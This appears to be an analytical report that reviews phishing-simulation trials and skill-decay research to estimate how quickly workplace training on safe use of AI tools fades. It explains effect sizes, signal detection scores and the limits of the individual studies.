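# How fast safe-use training wears off: lessons from phishing tests for training staff on AI tools

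## Safe-use training and why phishing tests are the main evidence about it

Safe-use training aims to teach staff to use a tool without causing harm. In this report, the tools are AI chatbots, AI assistants inside office software, and AI agents that carry out tasks in other programs. Employers usually deliver the training once a year as a short online course with a quiz at the end. The quiz measures what staff know that day, but few organisations check whether they still act on it months later. The best evidence on that comes from phishing tests, in which researchers have for nearly twenty years sent staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and counted who falls for them.

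A customer support employee who passed a course on AI tools eleven months ago might, with a reply due within the hour, be about to paste a long complaint ticket into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The ticket contains the client's name, email address and account number, and part of an internal report on what went wrong. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) gives almost the same example of how ordinary work puts personal data into a chatbot. The employer's records would list this employee as fully trained, with a month to go before the next course, but they wouldn't show how much effect the last one still has.

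Safe-use training may have no effect because the employee has forgotten the rule. But the employee may also remember the rule well enough to pass a quiz on it, yet fail to notice under a deadline that it applies. Or the employee may notice and paste the ticket into an AI tool anyway, because the summary saves twenty minutes and nobody is likely to find out. Repeating the course is an obvious remedy for forgetting, but it may do little to stop deliberate shortcuts, which are common in computer security generally. Dobrontei (2026), in *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027*, found that 21% of people know how to create strong passwords and don't do it.

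The same survey, of 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore, also covered AI tools. According to the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), 32% of those who use AI at work had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer knowing. Among AI users, 56% had received no security or privacy training on it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the previous year's edition put the sharing figure at 43%, but that edition covered seven countries, so the drop is poor evidence of improvement.

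Surveys like these also depend on what people remember and will admit, a problem that logs avoid. The firm Harmonic Security sampled a million prompts and 20,000 files that people submitted to AI tools in the second quarter of 2025, and found sensitive information in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025). But these figures don't include whether the people who submitted them had ever taken a course, or how long ago.

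*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring the effect of instruction. It surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Their knowledge of how ChatGPT stores and processes what they type was low overall, but higher among those whose employer had a policy on such tools. A one-off survey cannot show that the policies taught employees anything, because employers careful enough to write a policy may hire better-informed people.

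Security awareness training is a general course on security threats, often taken online and repeated once a year. *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for federal agencies, defines "awareness training" as the foundational programme for all personnel and "training" as instruction that builds the capacity to do a specific job. It acknowledges that organisations use the terms inconsistently. Its sample topics for all staff include using AI tools, alongside passwords and data handling, so what an employer calls its AI training may be a few screens in the annual security course.

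*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a trial of one such annual course at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital organisation. The course consists of instructional videos and interactive quizzes. The personnel system assigns it to new employees in their first weeks and again 365 days after they finish it. On average, 83.7% of employees were up to date with the course when a test email reached them.

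### One phishing simulation, step by step

A phishing email is made to look like a message from a trusted sender so that the recipient will click a link, open an attachment or give up a password. A phishing simulation is a harmless imitation that an organisation sends to its own staff. UC San Diego Health ran eight rounds of simulations between January and October 2023, about one a month.

Security staff first choose a lure, the story the email tells, such as a change to the holiday policy, a traffic ticket or a document shared by a colleague. They then set the mail system to let the message through, because a working filter would quarantine it. In two of the months these settings failed for a group of employees, and Ho and colleagues had to discard those groups' data. In two early months Microsoft's own software may also have followed some of the links automatically, so they deleted every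 click from a Microsoft address.

The email then arrives among the day's ordinary mail. Employees know that the hospital runs such tests but not when. If our employee doesn't click, they get no lesson and no sign that the message was a test. If they click, the browser opens a page that explains the email was a simulation and teaches them how to spot the next one, through either text or a short question-and-answer exercise. Showing a lesson immediately after someone fails a test is called embedded training. The employee can press a button at the bottom to confirm that they have finished, but they can just as easily close the page after one second. The software logs the click, the seconds spent on the page and whether the employee pressed the button. A month later, another email arrives with another lure.

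Organisations differ in what they count as failing a phishing test, which affects how to read every failure rate that follows. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested 4,554 employees of a Swiss company with a link to a fake login page. Employees failed, and saw the lesson, only if they entered a user name and password. The researchers reasoned that people often click to inspect a site before deciding whether to trust it. At UC San Diego Health, clicking the link counted as a failure, so the two trials' failure rates are not comparable.

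### Reading the numbers

The click rate is the share of recipients who click the link in a simulated phishing email. The reporting rate is the share who report the email as suspicious, usually with a button in the mail program. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated emails that an American university sent to 19,341 staff over 17 rounds. The click rate was 12.47% and the reporting rate was 5.62%. Even if nobody both clicked and reported, more than four emails in five drew neither response. Many of those recipients may have spotted the fraud and ignored it, but where the university tracked opening, only 35% of the emails were opened.

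A fall in the click rate after a course is weak evidence that the course worked unless there is a control group of untrained staff. Suppose 15% of staff click on a test email in January, take a course, and then 10% click in June. If the rate among untrained staff fell from 15% to 11% over the same months because the June email was less tempting, the course accounts for only one point of the five-point drop. Click rates can vary widely with the email. At UC San Diego Health, an email about an Outlook password caught 1.82% of recipients and one about holiday policy caught 30.80%. An employer could therefore produce almost any trend by choosing the order of the emails.

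The control group must also resemble the trained group, and the reliable way to ensure this is to assign employees at random. If 200 of an organisation's 1,000 employees are habitual clickers, choosing 500 employees at random for training will put about 100 habitual clickers in each group. If the employer trains 500 volunteers instead, perhaps only 40 of them will be habitual clickers, and the trained group will click less even before training. A difference caused by who is in each group, rather than by the training, is called a selection effect.

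Embedded training shows its lesson only to people who click, which creates a selection effect. In the logs that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees who had clicked on one simulation clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, against 9.25% for those who had not. Most of this gap arises because people prone to clicking are the ones who get lessons, so it doesn't show that the lesson doubled the risk. The randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to groups before the first email goes out. In the hospital trial, a computer put 19,789 employees into five groups, four with different styles of lesson and one control group. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary "404" error page with no mention of phishing. Lain and colleagues likewise never told people in their control group that they had failed, because the news alone would have worked as a reminder.

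Researchers express the size of an effect in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose that 10% of the control group click and 8% of the trained group do. The difference is two percentage points (10 minus 8), or a relative fall of 20%, since two is a fifth of ten. Both are correct, and a firm selling training will tend to prefer the 20%. Percentage points are more useful to an employer deciding whether a course is worth everyone's time, because they show how many clicks the training prevents, which here is two for every 100 emails.

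Trials often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of clicking are the number of people who click divided by the number who don't. If 20 of 100 untrained people click, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 trained people click, their odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 favours the training. Clicks fell by half in this example, though a reader could mistake the 0.44 for a 56% fall. The rarer clicking is, the closer the fall in odds is to the fall in clicks.

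Researchers use odds ratios despite this awkwardness because the statistical models that adjust for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures produce them directly. The hospital trial gave an odds ratio of 0.905 for embedded training, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.863 to 0.950. That range excludes 1, which would mean no effect, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Here is what an odds ratio of 0.905 means at three different starting failure rates.

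| Click rate without training | Click rate with training | Difference in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2 | 9% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 | 9% |
| 30% | 27.9% | 2.1 | 7% |

Ho and colleagues describe the result as a user being 9.5% less likely to fail, though strictly it is the odds of failing that fall by 9.5%. They also report that the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Applying the odds ratio of 0.905 to the control group's failure rate, which averaged about 13.8% over the ten lures, gives a drop of only 1.1 points. The 1.7 is a simple average of raw differences, while the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for other influences and leaves out the first month. By either figure, training prevents one or two clicks per hundred emails.

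UC San Diego's own news article, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, reported the trial's 1.7-point reduction as a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking. Taken literally, that would be a fall from 13.8% to 13.5%, several times smaller than what the trial found. When reading about training, it helps to check whether each percentage is a share of all the emails or a share of the clicks.

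### Why phishing, of all things

Researchers have studied phishing far more than any other security habit. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, reviewed 142 papers on training staff in security. Of these, 42 covered phishing-type deception, nine covered passwords, eight covered malicious software and one covered wireless networks. Most of the rest dealt with security in general. However, most of the studies in the review had no proper experimental design, and many tested small samples or people who weren't employees. Phishing also stands out from the other topics because it allows good experiments.

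Phishing tests are the main evidence partly because every employee with a mailbox repeatedly has to decide whether to trust an email, so an employer can test the same people monthly for years. The university staff in the Hydari data went through an average of ten simulations each.

Phishing tests also take place during ordinary work, and software records the outcome. Most studies of security training rely on weaker measures. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, summarises a later analysis in which Prümmer's group pooled 69 studies. Of these, 48 measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 measured behaviour, sometimes only by asking people about it. Training improved knowledge and attitudes much more than behaviour. We would therefore learn little from a quiz score about what the employee with the ticket will do, since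 they may already know the right answer. A log of clicks is closer to measuring what employees do, which is what the employer cares about.

Finally, an employer can easily assign lessons at random, because the same click can open a different page for each group. Annual courses are harder to study this way. Everyone at UC San Diego Health had to take the course, so there was no untrained group to compare. Ho and colleagues instead compared people by how recently they had taken it. Due dates depended on hiring dates, so each monthly email reached some people days after their course and others eleven months after it. They found no meaningful difference between them. Hiring dates are not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the trial of embedded lessons, but it bears directly on whether a course still has an effect after eleven months.

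Spotting a fraudulent email means distrusting something a stranger sent, whereas an employee who pastes a client's ticket into a chatbot does so unprompted, for a good reason, and often with a tool the employer supplied. Training might wear off faster for one habit than for the other, or might never have changed what employees paste into chatbots, and only tests on AI tools can show whether either is true.

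## How fast the trained skill fades

In 1879 and 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then learned the same lists again. He measured his memory by how much less effort relearning took. If a list took 25 repetitions at first and 20 on relearning, he had saved 20%. The savings, plotted against the waiting time, form a forgetting curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens.

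Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros, who was 22, as the only subject. Ebbinghaus had saved 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day, 25% after six days and 21% after 31 days. Dros saved 47%, 32%, 17% and 4%. The curves have much the same shape until the last point, which may be low because Dros learned all the 31-day lists early in the experiment, when learning went faster. Ebbinghaus also fitted a formula to his results:

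share saved = 1.84 ÷ ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

Here t is the time in minutes and the logarithm is to base 10. The formula gives 30% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Ebbinghaus warned that the formula only summarised his own results and might not hold for other people.

Nonsense syllables are especially hard to remember, so meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are better evidence of how fast people lose skills they learn for a purpose. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes the best-known one, which Arthur and colleagues published in 1998. They used 189 results from 53 articles to compare performance after training with performance after a period without practice. They measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit for how widely scores spread around the average. People lost almost nothing within a day (0.01) but 1.40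 after a year or more, which would put the average trainee below about nine in ten freshly trained people. However, half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only about four came from gaps of more than a year.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from training relevant to organisations, found a smaller average loss of 0.38. The loss had no clear linear relationship with how long people had gone without using the skill.

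Tatel's own analysis covered 457 reports. In its published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. The 6.5 months isn't a refresher interval that suits every course, because Tatel included only skills with a physical component, such as typing or putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe, and left out tests in which people recognise the right answer. Sorting phishing from genuine mail is closer to recognition. Employees also use that skill every day when they judge emails, though they seldom learn whether they judged correctly.

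### Scoring the skill

To measure how well people spot phishing, researchers often show them a mixture of phishing and genuine emails and ask which are which. Counting only the phishing emails they catch would give full marks to someone who calls everything phishing. Signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring yes-or-no judgements, avoids this by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of phishing emails that a person calls phishing. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine emails that the person calls phishing. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

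d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who flags the same share of phishing emails as genuine ones has a d′ of 0 and cannot tell them apart.

The response criterion, c, measures which way a person leans when unsure:

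c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A c of 0 means the person leans neither way. A negative c means they are quick to call an email phishing, and a positive c means they are inclined to trust it.

Suppose an employee sorts ten phishing emails and ten genuine ones, then takes one of two courses, either a frightening talk about criminals or a lesson on how to read a web address.

| | Phishing emails caught | Genuine emails wrongly called phishing | d′ | c |
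|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After the frightening talk | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After learning to read addresses | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The figure in the last row is z(90%) − z(20%) = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Both courses raise the number of phishing emails caught from seven to nine. The talk does this only by making the employee more suspicious, so they also throw away three more genuine messages. The lesson on addresses doubles the employee's ability to tell phishing emails from genuine ones.

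Scores from so few emails are imprecise. Catching nine phishing emails instead of eight raises d′ by 0.44, so researchers average over many people, and even those averages have a wide margin of error.

### A year at a German state office

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020), the longest of the phishing studies, followed the effect of a new security tutorial for twelve months. The tutorial was given at a German state office for land surveying and geographical data, which has about 2,200 employees. It was compulsory, lasted three to four hours and covered general security and passwords as well as phishing. Most staff took it in October 2018, in groups of up to forty. Instructors showed example emails one at a time, asked the audience whether each was phishing, had someone justify the answer, and then explained the correct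 answer. Much of the phishing part dealt with links, because a well-made phishing email can look normal until the reader checks where the link leads.

The test was a voluntary online quiz in which people played a fictional office worker and judged twenty screenshots, ten phishing and ten genuine. Each group took it at a different point, and almost everyone took it only once. This stopped people from improving through practice on the quiz, but the average could change simply because a different group was answering. The researchers analysed 409 people, including the groups that received a reminder after six months. They excluded 26 others who admitted looking up answers and four who called every email phishing.

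The table below shows the mean scores of the groups that got no reminder. The fourth column gives the retained gain, the share of the improvement right after the tutorial that remained at the later test. At four months, for example, the score was 0.49 above the starting level, compared with 1.02 right after the tutorial, so the retained gain was 48%.

| When the group took the quiz | People | Mean d′ | Retained gain | Gain expected with a four-month half-life |
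|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – | – |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% | 100% |
| Four months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% | 50% |
| Six months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% | 35% |
| Eight months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% | 25% |
| Twelve months | 36 | 1.55 | 43% | 13% |

Right after the tutorial, people caught 80% of the phishing emails, up from 62%. The criterion, a measure of bias towards calling emails phishing or legitimate, stayed within about 0.15 of zero throughout, so the tutorial taught people to tell the two apart and did not just make them warier.

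The last column assumes that the remaining gain halves every four months, so the share left after t months is 0.5^(t/4). The results at four, six and eight months fit this almost exactly. The twelve-month result doesn't, since that group scored higher than the six- and eight-month groups without any further training.

Something outside the tutorial, such as news reports or talk in the office, might have raised the score. Reinheimer and colleagues tested this group partly to detect such influences. But the difference could also be due to chance. The average of 36 scores this spread out has a margin of error of about 0.35 in either direction, and the score they found was only 0.31 above the 1.24 expected from the half-life.

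With margins this wide, other curves fit just as well. The gain could have dropped to a little over a third by the fourth month and then stayed there, much as Ebbinghaus's curve flattens. If training on chatbots faded as this tutorial did, the employee who took a course eleven months ago would have about 15% of the original gain left with a four-month half-life, or about 37% with the flat curve.

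The comparison between groups is also flawed, because the researchers assigned people at random within two pools that differed. Staff who could not attend in October took a later session, and all of them went into the groups tested before or straight after the tutorial. The groups tested from four months onwards had all attended in October. If those who missed October were busier or less interested in security, their scores are a poor baseline for everyone else, and every retained gain in the table is off by an unknown amount.

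### Why "worn off after six months" misreads the study

Scores at four months were significantly higher than before the tutorial, but scores at six and eight months were not. Reinheimer and colleagues therefore wrote that the impact "wore off after six months" and recommended a reminder after half a year. The trade article *Phishing Awareness Training is Far From Permanent*, in CPO Magazine, reported that employers need to repeat the training at least every six months to maintain its effects.

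A difference counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Comparisons of small groups often miss real differences. With 72 people tested before the tutorial and 37 at six months, and scores as spread out as these, the researchers had at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.6 or larger, which is about 60% of the original gain. The difference they found at six months was 0.34. If that were the true difference, a comparison of this size would miss it about two times in three.

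At six months, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.75, so the tutorial's effect may have vanished, or three quarters of it may have remained. The result therefore doesn't show that staff were back where they started.

The results don't show that anything special happened between the fourth and sixth months. The mean score fell by only 0.15, well within what chance could produce between two groups of about 35. The four-month result was just significant (p = 0.034), the six-month result was not (p = 0.123), and the twelve-month result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). If significance were the test of whether the training still worked, these results would mean that it had worn off by six months and nearly come back by twelve.

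The study does support the claim that staff lost a large part of the gain early. The best estimate is that about half was gone by the fourth month. Nobody took the quiz between the day of the tutorial and that point, so the data can't show whether a reminder would work better after one month or three. Six months is a reasonable guess for a reminder, but that figure depends on the size of the groups as much as on how fast people forgot. With 500 people in each group, the same averages would have been statistically significant at six, eight and twelve months, and the conclusion might have been that the training lasts a year.

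### Which tricks people forget

To fill the gap between four and six months, some of the same researchers turned the phishing part of the tutorial into an online course for students (Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, *Phishing awareness and education*, 2022). The course had twelve chapters, each ending in exercises students had to pass before going on, and took 108 minutes on average in trial runs. Students sorted the same emails before the course, straight after it and five months later. Their d′ rose from 1.28 to 2.66, then fell to 2.47, so they kept 86% of their gain.

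That is far better than the 48% at four months in the state office. Berens and colleagues suggest that compulsory exercises may have helped, because people can sit through a tutorial without paying attention. That's plausible, but the study's design allows other explanations. It used the same screenshots in all three quizzes, so the students may have recognised individual emails or benefited from practice. The researchers paid them, and most were used to online courses. Of the 46 who started, only 20 finished, and the researchers could match the answers of just 16. If the students who forgot most dropped out, the average would look better than it should. Berens and colleagues call for larger studies, but still conclude that a reminder after about six months is soon enough.

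The most useful part of the study is its breakdown by type of trick, because the students did not forget all of them equally.

| Trick | Caught before | Straight after | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to an unrelated address | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Real company name placed in the wrong part of the address | 73% | 95% | 98% |
| Dangerous attachment | 47% | 94% | 84% |
| Small misspelling in the address | 46% | 71% | 42% |

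The students kept what they had learned about unrelated addresses and misplaced company names, but after five months they were no better at noticing small misspellings than before the course. One misspelled address fooled 14 of the 16, even though they could see it in the bar at the bottom of the window. The first two skills probably lasted because they depend on a simple rule about which part of an address identifies its owner. To catch a misspelling, such as "vodafon" for "vodafone", readers have to check every letter of a familiar name, and even people who know the trick can miss it. The figures for misspellings rest on only 48 judgements (16 students and three emails), but luck alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 34 correct judgements to 20.

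More frequent training looks like a poor remedy for that trick. Berens and colleagues propose that companies watch for others registering domain names similar to their own, and that email programs display addresses so that odd spellings are easier to see.

The researchers also misread their criterion, c, as a sign that the students were overcautious and called too many emails phishing. The students' c was 0.27 before the course and 0.25 five months after it. With the usual formula, a positive c means that they leaned towards trust before the course and had gone back to doing so five months later. Their answers before the course fit this reading, since they called only 63% of the phishing emails phishing but accepted 80% of the genuine ones. The researchers suggest short refreshers to show people that they needn't be so careful, which would make them lean further towards trust.

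### Shorter follow-ups, and one that later papers cite backwards

Most other studies stopped earlier. Slides from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory describe a test at a Portuguese internet provider, where people who had received lessons by email did not do significantly worse after seven days than after two. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2009) reports a larger field study of 515 people, in which those who received embedded training still benefited 28 days later. *NoPhish App Evaluation* (Canova, Volkamer and colleagues, 2015) evaluates a phone game that teaches players over eight levels to judge web addresses. Players were better at this right after the game and still better than before it five months later, but the study was small, and Canova and colleagues' slides list 19 participants.

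These follow-ups have often served as evidence that the effect of training lasts at least as long as the researchers kept checking. Zhang's *Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training* (2018) should not be used this way, because Zhang concludes that any benefit from a single session "evaporates within a month". Yet Reinheimer and colleagues cite the paper as showing a significant effect after 45 days, and Berens and colleagues summarise it as showing that the effect "still lasts".

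Zhang tested students in three sections of a university course in the American Midwest, each with about 150 people. The students took a twenty-question security quiz, had a lesson in class a week later, and immediately retook the quiz. One section then took a third quiz after 15 days, another after 30 and the last after 45.

| Section | Before the lesson | Straight after | At the last quiz | Retained gain |
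|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retested after 15 days | 12.55 | 14.71 | 12.85 | 14% |
| Retested after 30 days | 12.50 | 14.11 | 12.78 | 17% |
| Retested after 45 days | 12.48 | 14.51 | 12.95 | 23% |

Later papers report that the section retested after 45 days still scored significantly higher than before the lesson, but the same table shows that more than three quarters of the gain had gone. Statistical significance alone doesn't show an employer how much of the training's effect remains. Even the remaining gain may be overstated, because the section's sample had shrunk to 74 people, compared with 122 and 112 in the other two, and Zhang suspects that the students who still came to class near the end of the semester were the more motivated ones.

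Zhang also distinguished practical knowledge from technical knowledge, which goes beyond what ordinary computer use requires. After 15 days, the gain in technical knowledge was undetectable, but some of the gain in practical knowledge remained. That fits common sense, since people retain the knowledge they use.

Zhang's students lost over four fifths of their gain in two weeks, while Berens's lost a seventh in five months. Part of the gap surely comes from the teaching, since Zhang's students had one lesson in class and Berens's had twelve chapters with compulsory exercises. The quizzes account for some of it too. Zhang gave the same questions before and straight after the lesson, then slightly different ones at the end. The students' second score was therefore probably raised by having seen the questions before, and that benefit disappeared when the questions changed. Berens and colleagues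 used the same emails throughout, so any such benefit stayed in the final score and made the training look more durable. An employer that repeats the same quiz every year may overestimate how long its training lasts for the same reason.

### Skill in a quiz and conduct at work

Except for the two field studies of lessons sent by email, all these results come from tests in which people knew they were looking for something suspicious. Reinheimer and colleagues describe their quiz as a best case. People judged one email at a time with nothing else to do, and the mouse pointer already rested on the link, so they could see the true address. Half of the emails were phishing, a far higher share than in a normal inbox.

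The researchers chose the quiz because testing every trick with simulated emails would have taken weeks for each group, blurring the intervals they wanted to measure. It would also have needed extra permissions, for example from the works council, the body that represents German employees. They argue, rightly, that someone who can't recognise a phishing email when asked to look for one is unlikely to do so while busy. A low score therefore suggests that an employee would miss real phishing emails, but a high score doesn't show that the employee would think to check the address at all.

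These studies therefore measure how fast an ability fades, whether or not people use it. At UC San Diego Health, employees clicked on phishing links about as often soon after their annual course as eleven months later. If the course taught a skill that few people used on their own email, a quiz could still have shown that skill declining steeply over the same months.

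## What randomised trials of annual courses and lessons after a click found

To test whether annual training at UC San Diego Health wears off, Ho and colleagues modelled how an employee's odds of clicking change with the time since they finished the course. If staff learned something from the course and then forgot it, their odds of clicking should rise over the following months. Instead, the odds stayed almost flat, with an odds ratio of 0.998 for each additional 30 days (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000, p = 0.06).

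A ratio below 1 means that people clicked slightly less as time passed after the course, though chance could explain a change this small. Raising 0.998 to the eleventh power gives 0.978, so if 14.0% of staff clicked just after the course, about 13.7% would click eleven months later.

A fading benefit would look different. Suppose the course cut clicking from 14% to 12%, and half of that gain disappeared every four months, roughly as quiz scores fell at the German state office over the first eight months. Clicking would be back at 13.7% by the eleventh month, an odds ratio of about 1.014 for each 30 days. That is well outside the confidence interval, so even a modest benefit that faded this fast should have been visible.

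The flat click rate has two possible explanations. The course may never have changed how people handle their email, or it may have made them more careful for at least a year. To tell which, we would need to know how often people who have never taken the course click. A rate of 16% would mean the course had a lasting benefit of two percentage points, since trained staff held steady at 14%, while a rate of 14% would mean it had no benefit. But the hospital had no untrained staff to compare, and Ho and colleagues excluded anyone whom the personnel system had never assigned to the course.

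They conclude that the course does not provide significant protection. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, as they partly acknowledge when they discuss the missing control group. Still, their explanation is the more likely one. People in the quiz studies lost a good part of what they had learned within months, so a benefit that stayed level for a whole year would be surprising. The main complication is that many employees had presumably taken the same course in earlier years. The model measures only what the latest course adds, so it could miss knowledge that remains from earlier ones.

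For an employer, both explanations weaken the case for repeating the course every year, since staff had lost nothing by the eleventh month that a repeat could restore. Which explanation is right matters for whether new staff should take the course at all, because if the benefit is real and lasting, dropping the course would lose it. An employer could find out cheaply by postponing the course by a few months for a randomly chosen half of its new staff and comparing how often the two halves click.

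### Two comparisons with untrained staff

Back and Guerette (2021) compared trained and untrained staff among 2,000 employees of an American research university. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, those who had completed awareness training were more likely to click in the phishing test. But the researchers had not truly randomised the two groups, and up to six months may have passed between the training and the test email.

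*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a randomised trial at an American financial technology firm. One group of 6,023 employees watched videos about phishing and other scams and took a quiz. Another 6,026 did the same and then worked through exercises on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 took no course until the trial was over. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training period.

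In the control group, 9.8% clicked, compared with 10.5% of the trained staff. The control group reported the email 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the trained staff. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The control group had only 462 people because the firm had to train most of its staff to meet its regulatory obligations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in clicks is therefore wide, from about two percentage points fewer among trained staff to three and a half more. The trial rules out a large benefit but could easily have missed one of a point or two. The control group had probably also taken courses in earlier years, so the trial doesn't show what a first course achieves.

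Trained staff also seemed to click more than the control group on easy-to-spot emails and less on difficult ones. Rozema and Davis call this interaction not significant, although their p-value of 0.014 is below the usual 5% threshold. I still would not put much weight on it, because perhaps only 170 people in the control group received a difficult email.

### Lessons after a click at the hospital

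For its randomised trial of embedded lessons, the hospital took a text lesson and a question-and-answer lesson from the security company Proofpoint and made a second version of each, built around the email the employee had just clicked on. The table shows the average click rate over the ten lures for each of the five randomised groups.

| What people saw after clicking | Average click rate | Lessons completed | Median time on the page |
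|---|---|---|---|
| Error page (control group) | 13.8% | – | – |
| General text with four tips | 12.2% | 32.6% | 7 seconds |
| General questions and answers | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0 seconds |
| Text that marks the warning signs in the email they clicked on | 12.0% | 24.2% | 10 seconds |
| Questions about the email they clicked on | 12.1% | 23.5% | 6 seconds |

All four trained groups clicked 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points less than the control group. The similar results suggest that neither the tailoring nor the format mattered much. The benefit varied with the email's subject. When the email was about a new building evacuation plan, 11.7% of the control group clicked, compared with an average of 8.6% across the trained groups. When it was about holiday policy, the rates were 31.0% and 30.8%.

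These averages include many people who had never seen a lesson. Only 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, and the share who had clicked at least once rose steadily to 56% by the eighth, so for most of the trial the majority of the trained groups had received no training beyond the annual course. If a third of them had seen a lesson by the time an average email arrived, an overall gap of 1.7 points would mean a drop of about five points among that third. The lessons may therefore help the people who see them more than the overall gap would indicate. But an employer that buys the programme gets only the 1.7-point reduction overall, because it can't choose who clicks.

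### A trial in which the lesson page seemed to backfire

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, report a 15-month trial, from July 2019 to October 2020, at a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. In the trial, 14,733 staff each received eight simulated phishing emails, five with a link and three with an attachment. The same researchers later worked on the Swiss trial with the fake login page.

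The company randomly assigned people to twelve groups, each combining one of three settings for warnings on suspicious emails, one of two for lessons and one of two for feedback on reports. For the lessons, half of the participants saw a training page if they entered their password on a fake site or enabled macros (small programs inside a document). The page explained what had happened, pointed out the clues in the email and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional. The other half saw no training page.

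The half that got the lesson page clicked more, on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks) compared with 5.2% (3,087 clicks) in the other half. They also went on to enter a password or enable macros more often (2,730 times against 2,155), and more of them clicked on two or more emails (801 people against 647). Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

But the totals cast doubt on whether the lesson caused all of this. A lesson can only affect how people respond to emails that arrive after they have failed a test, so the two halves should contain about the same number of people who clicked at least once. Across the whole trial, 4,729 people made 6,680 clicks, so 1,951 were repeat clicks. If each half had the same number of clickers, the half with lessons made about 1,230 of the repeat clicks and the other half about 720.

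These results would mean that a voluntary web page increased repeat clicks by 70%, which is hard to believe, and the number of people who clicked repeatedly rose by only 24%. Part of the gap may come from first clicks, which the page could not have caused. It seems safer to conclude that the page didn't help than that it did harm. The warnings, in contrast, reduced clicks by well over half.

To look for an explanation, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Perhaps staff took the page as a sign that the company would catch their mistakes, and so became less careful.

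But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and far fewer can have seen the page. About a quarter of participants entered a password or enabled macros at least once, and only half of those were in the group that got lessons. If the respondents were typical, about 20 of them had seen the page, and the 43% was eight or nine people. The questionnaire also didn't test whether those who felt safe were the ones who clicked again. Lain and colleagues leave open whether people misread the page or simply trusted the IT department too much in general.

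### Being told versus being taught

*Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier, smaller trial at an organisation of about 6,000 people based in Washington, DC. The researchers picked 1,500 staff in proportion to job experience, and 1,359 remained after withdrawals and technical problems. Each received three phishing emails, in February, May and September 2011.

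In this trial, people in the control group who clicked saw a four-sentence notice that the email was a phishing test. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw the same information and a lesson that marked the warning signs in the email and explained how to avoid the next phishing email. The lessons differed in whether they stressed avoiding harm or risking it, and in whether the harm would fall on the reader or on colleagues.

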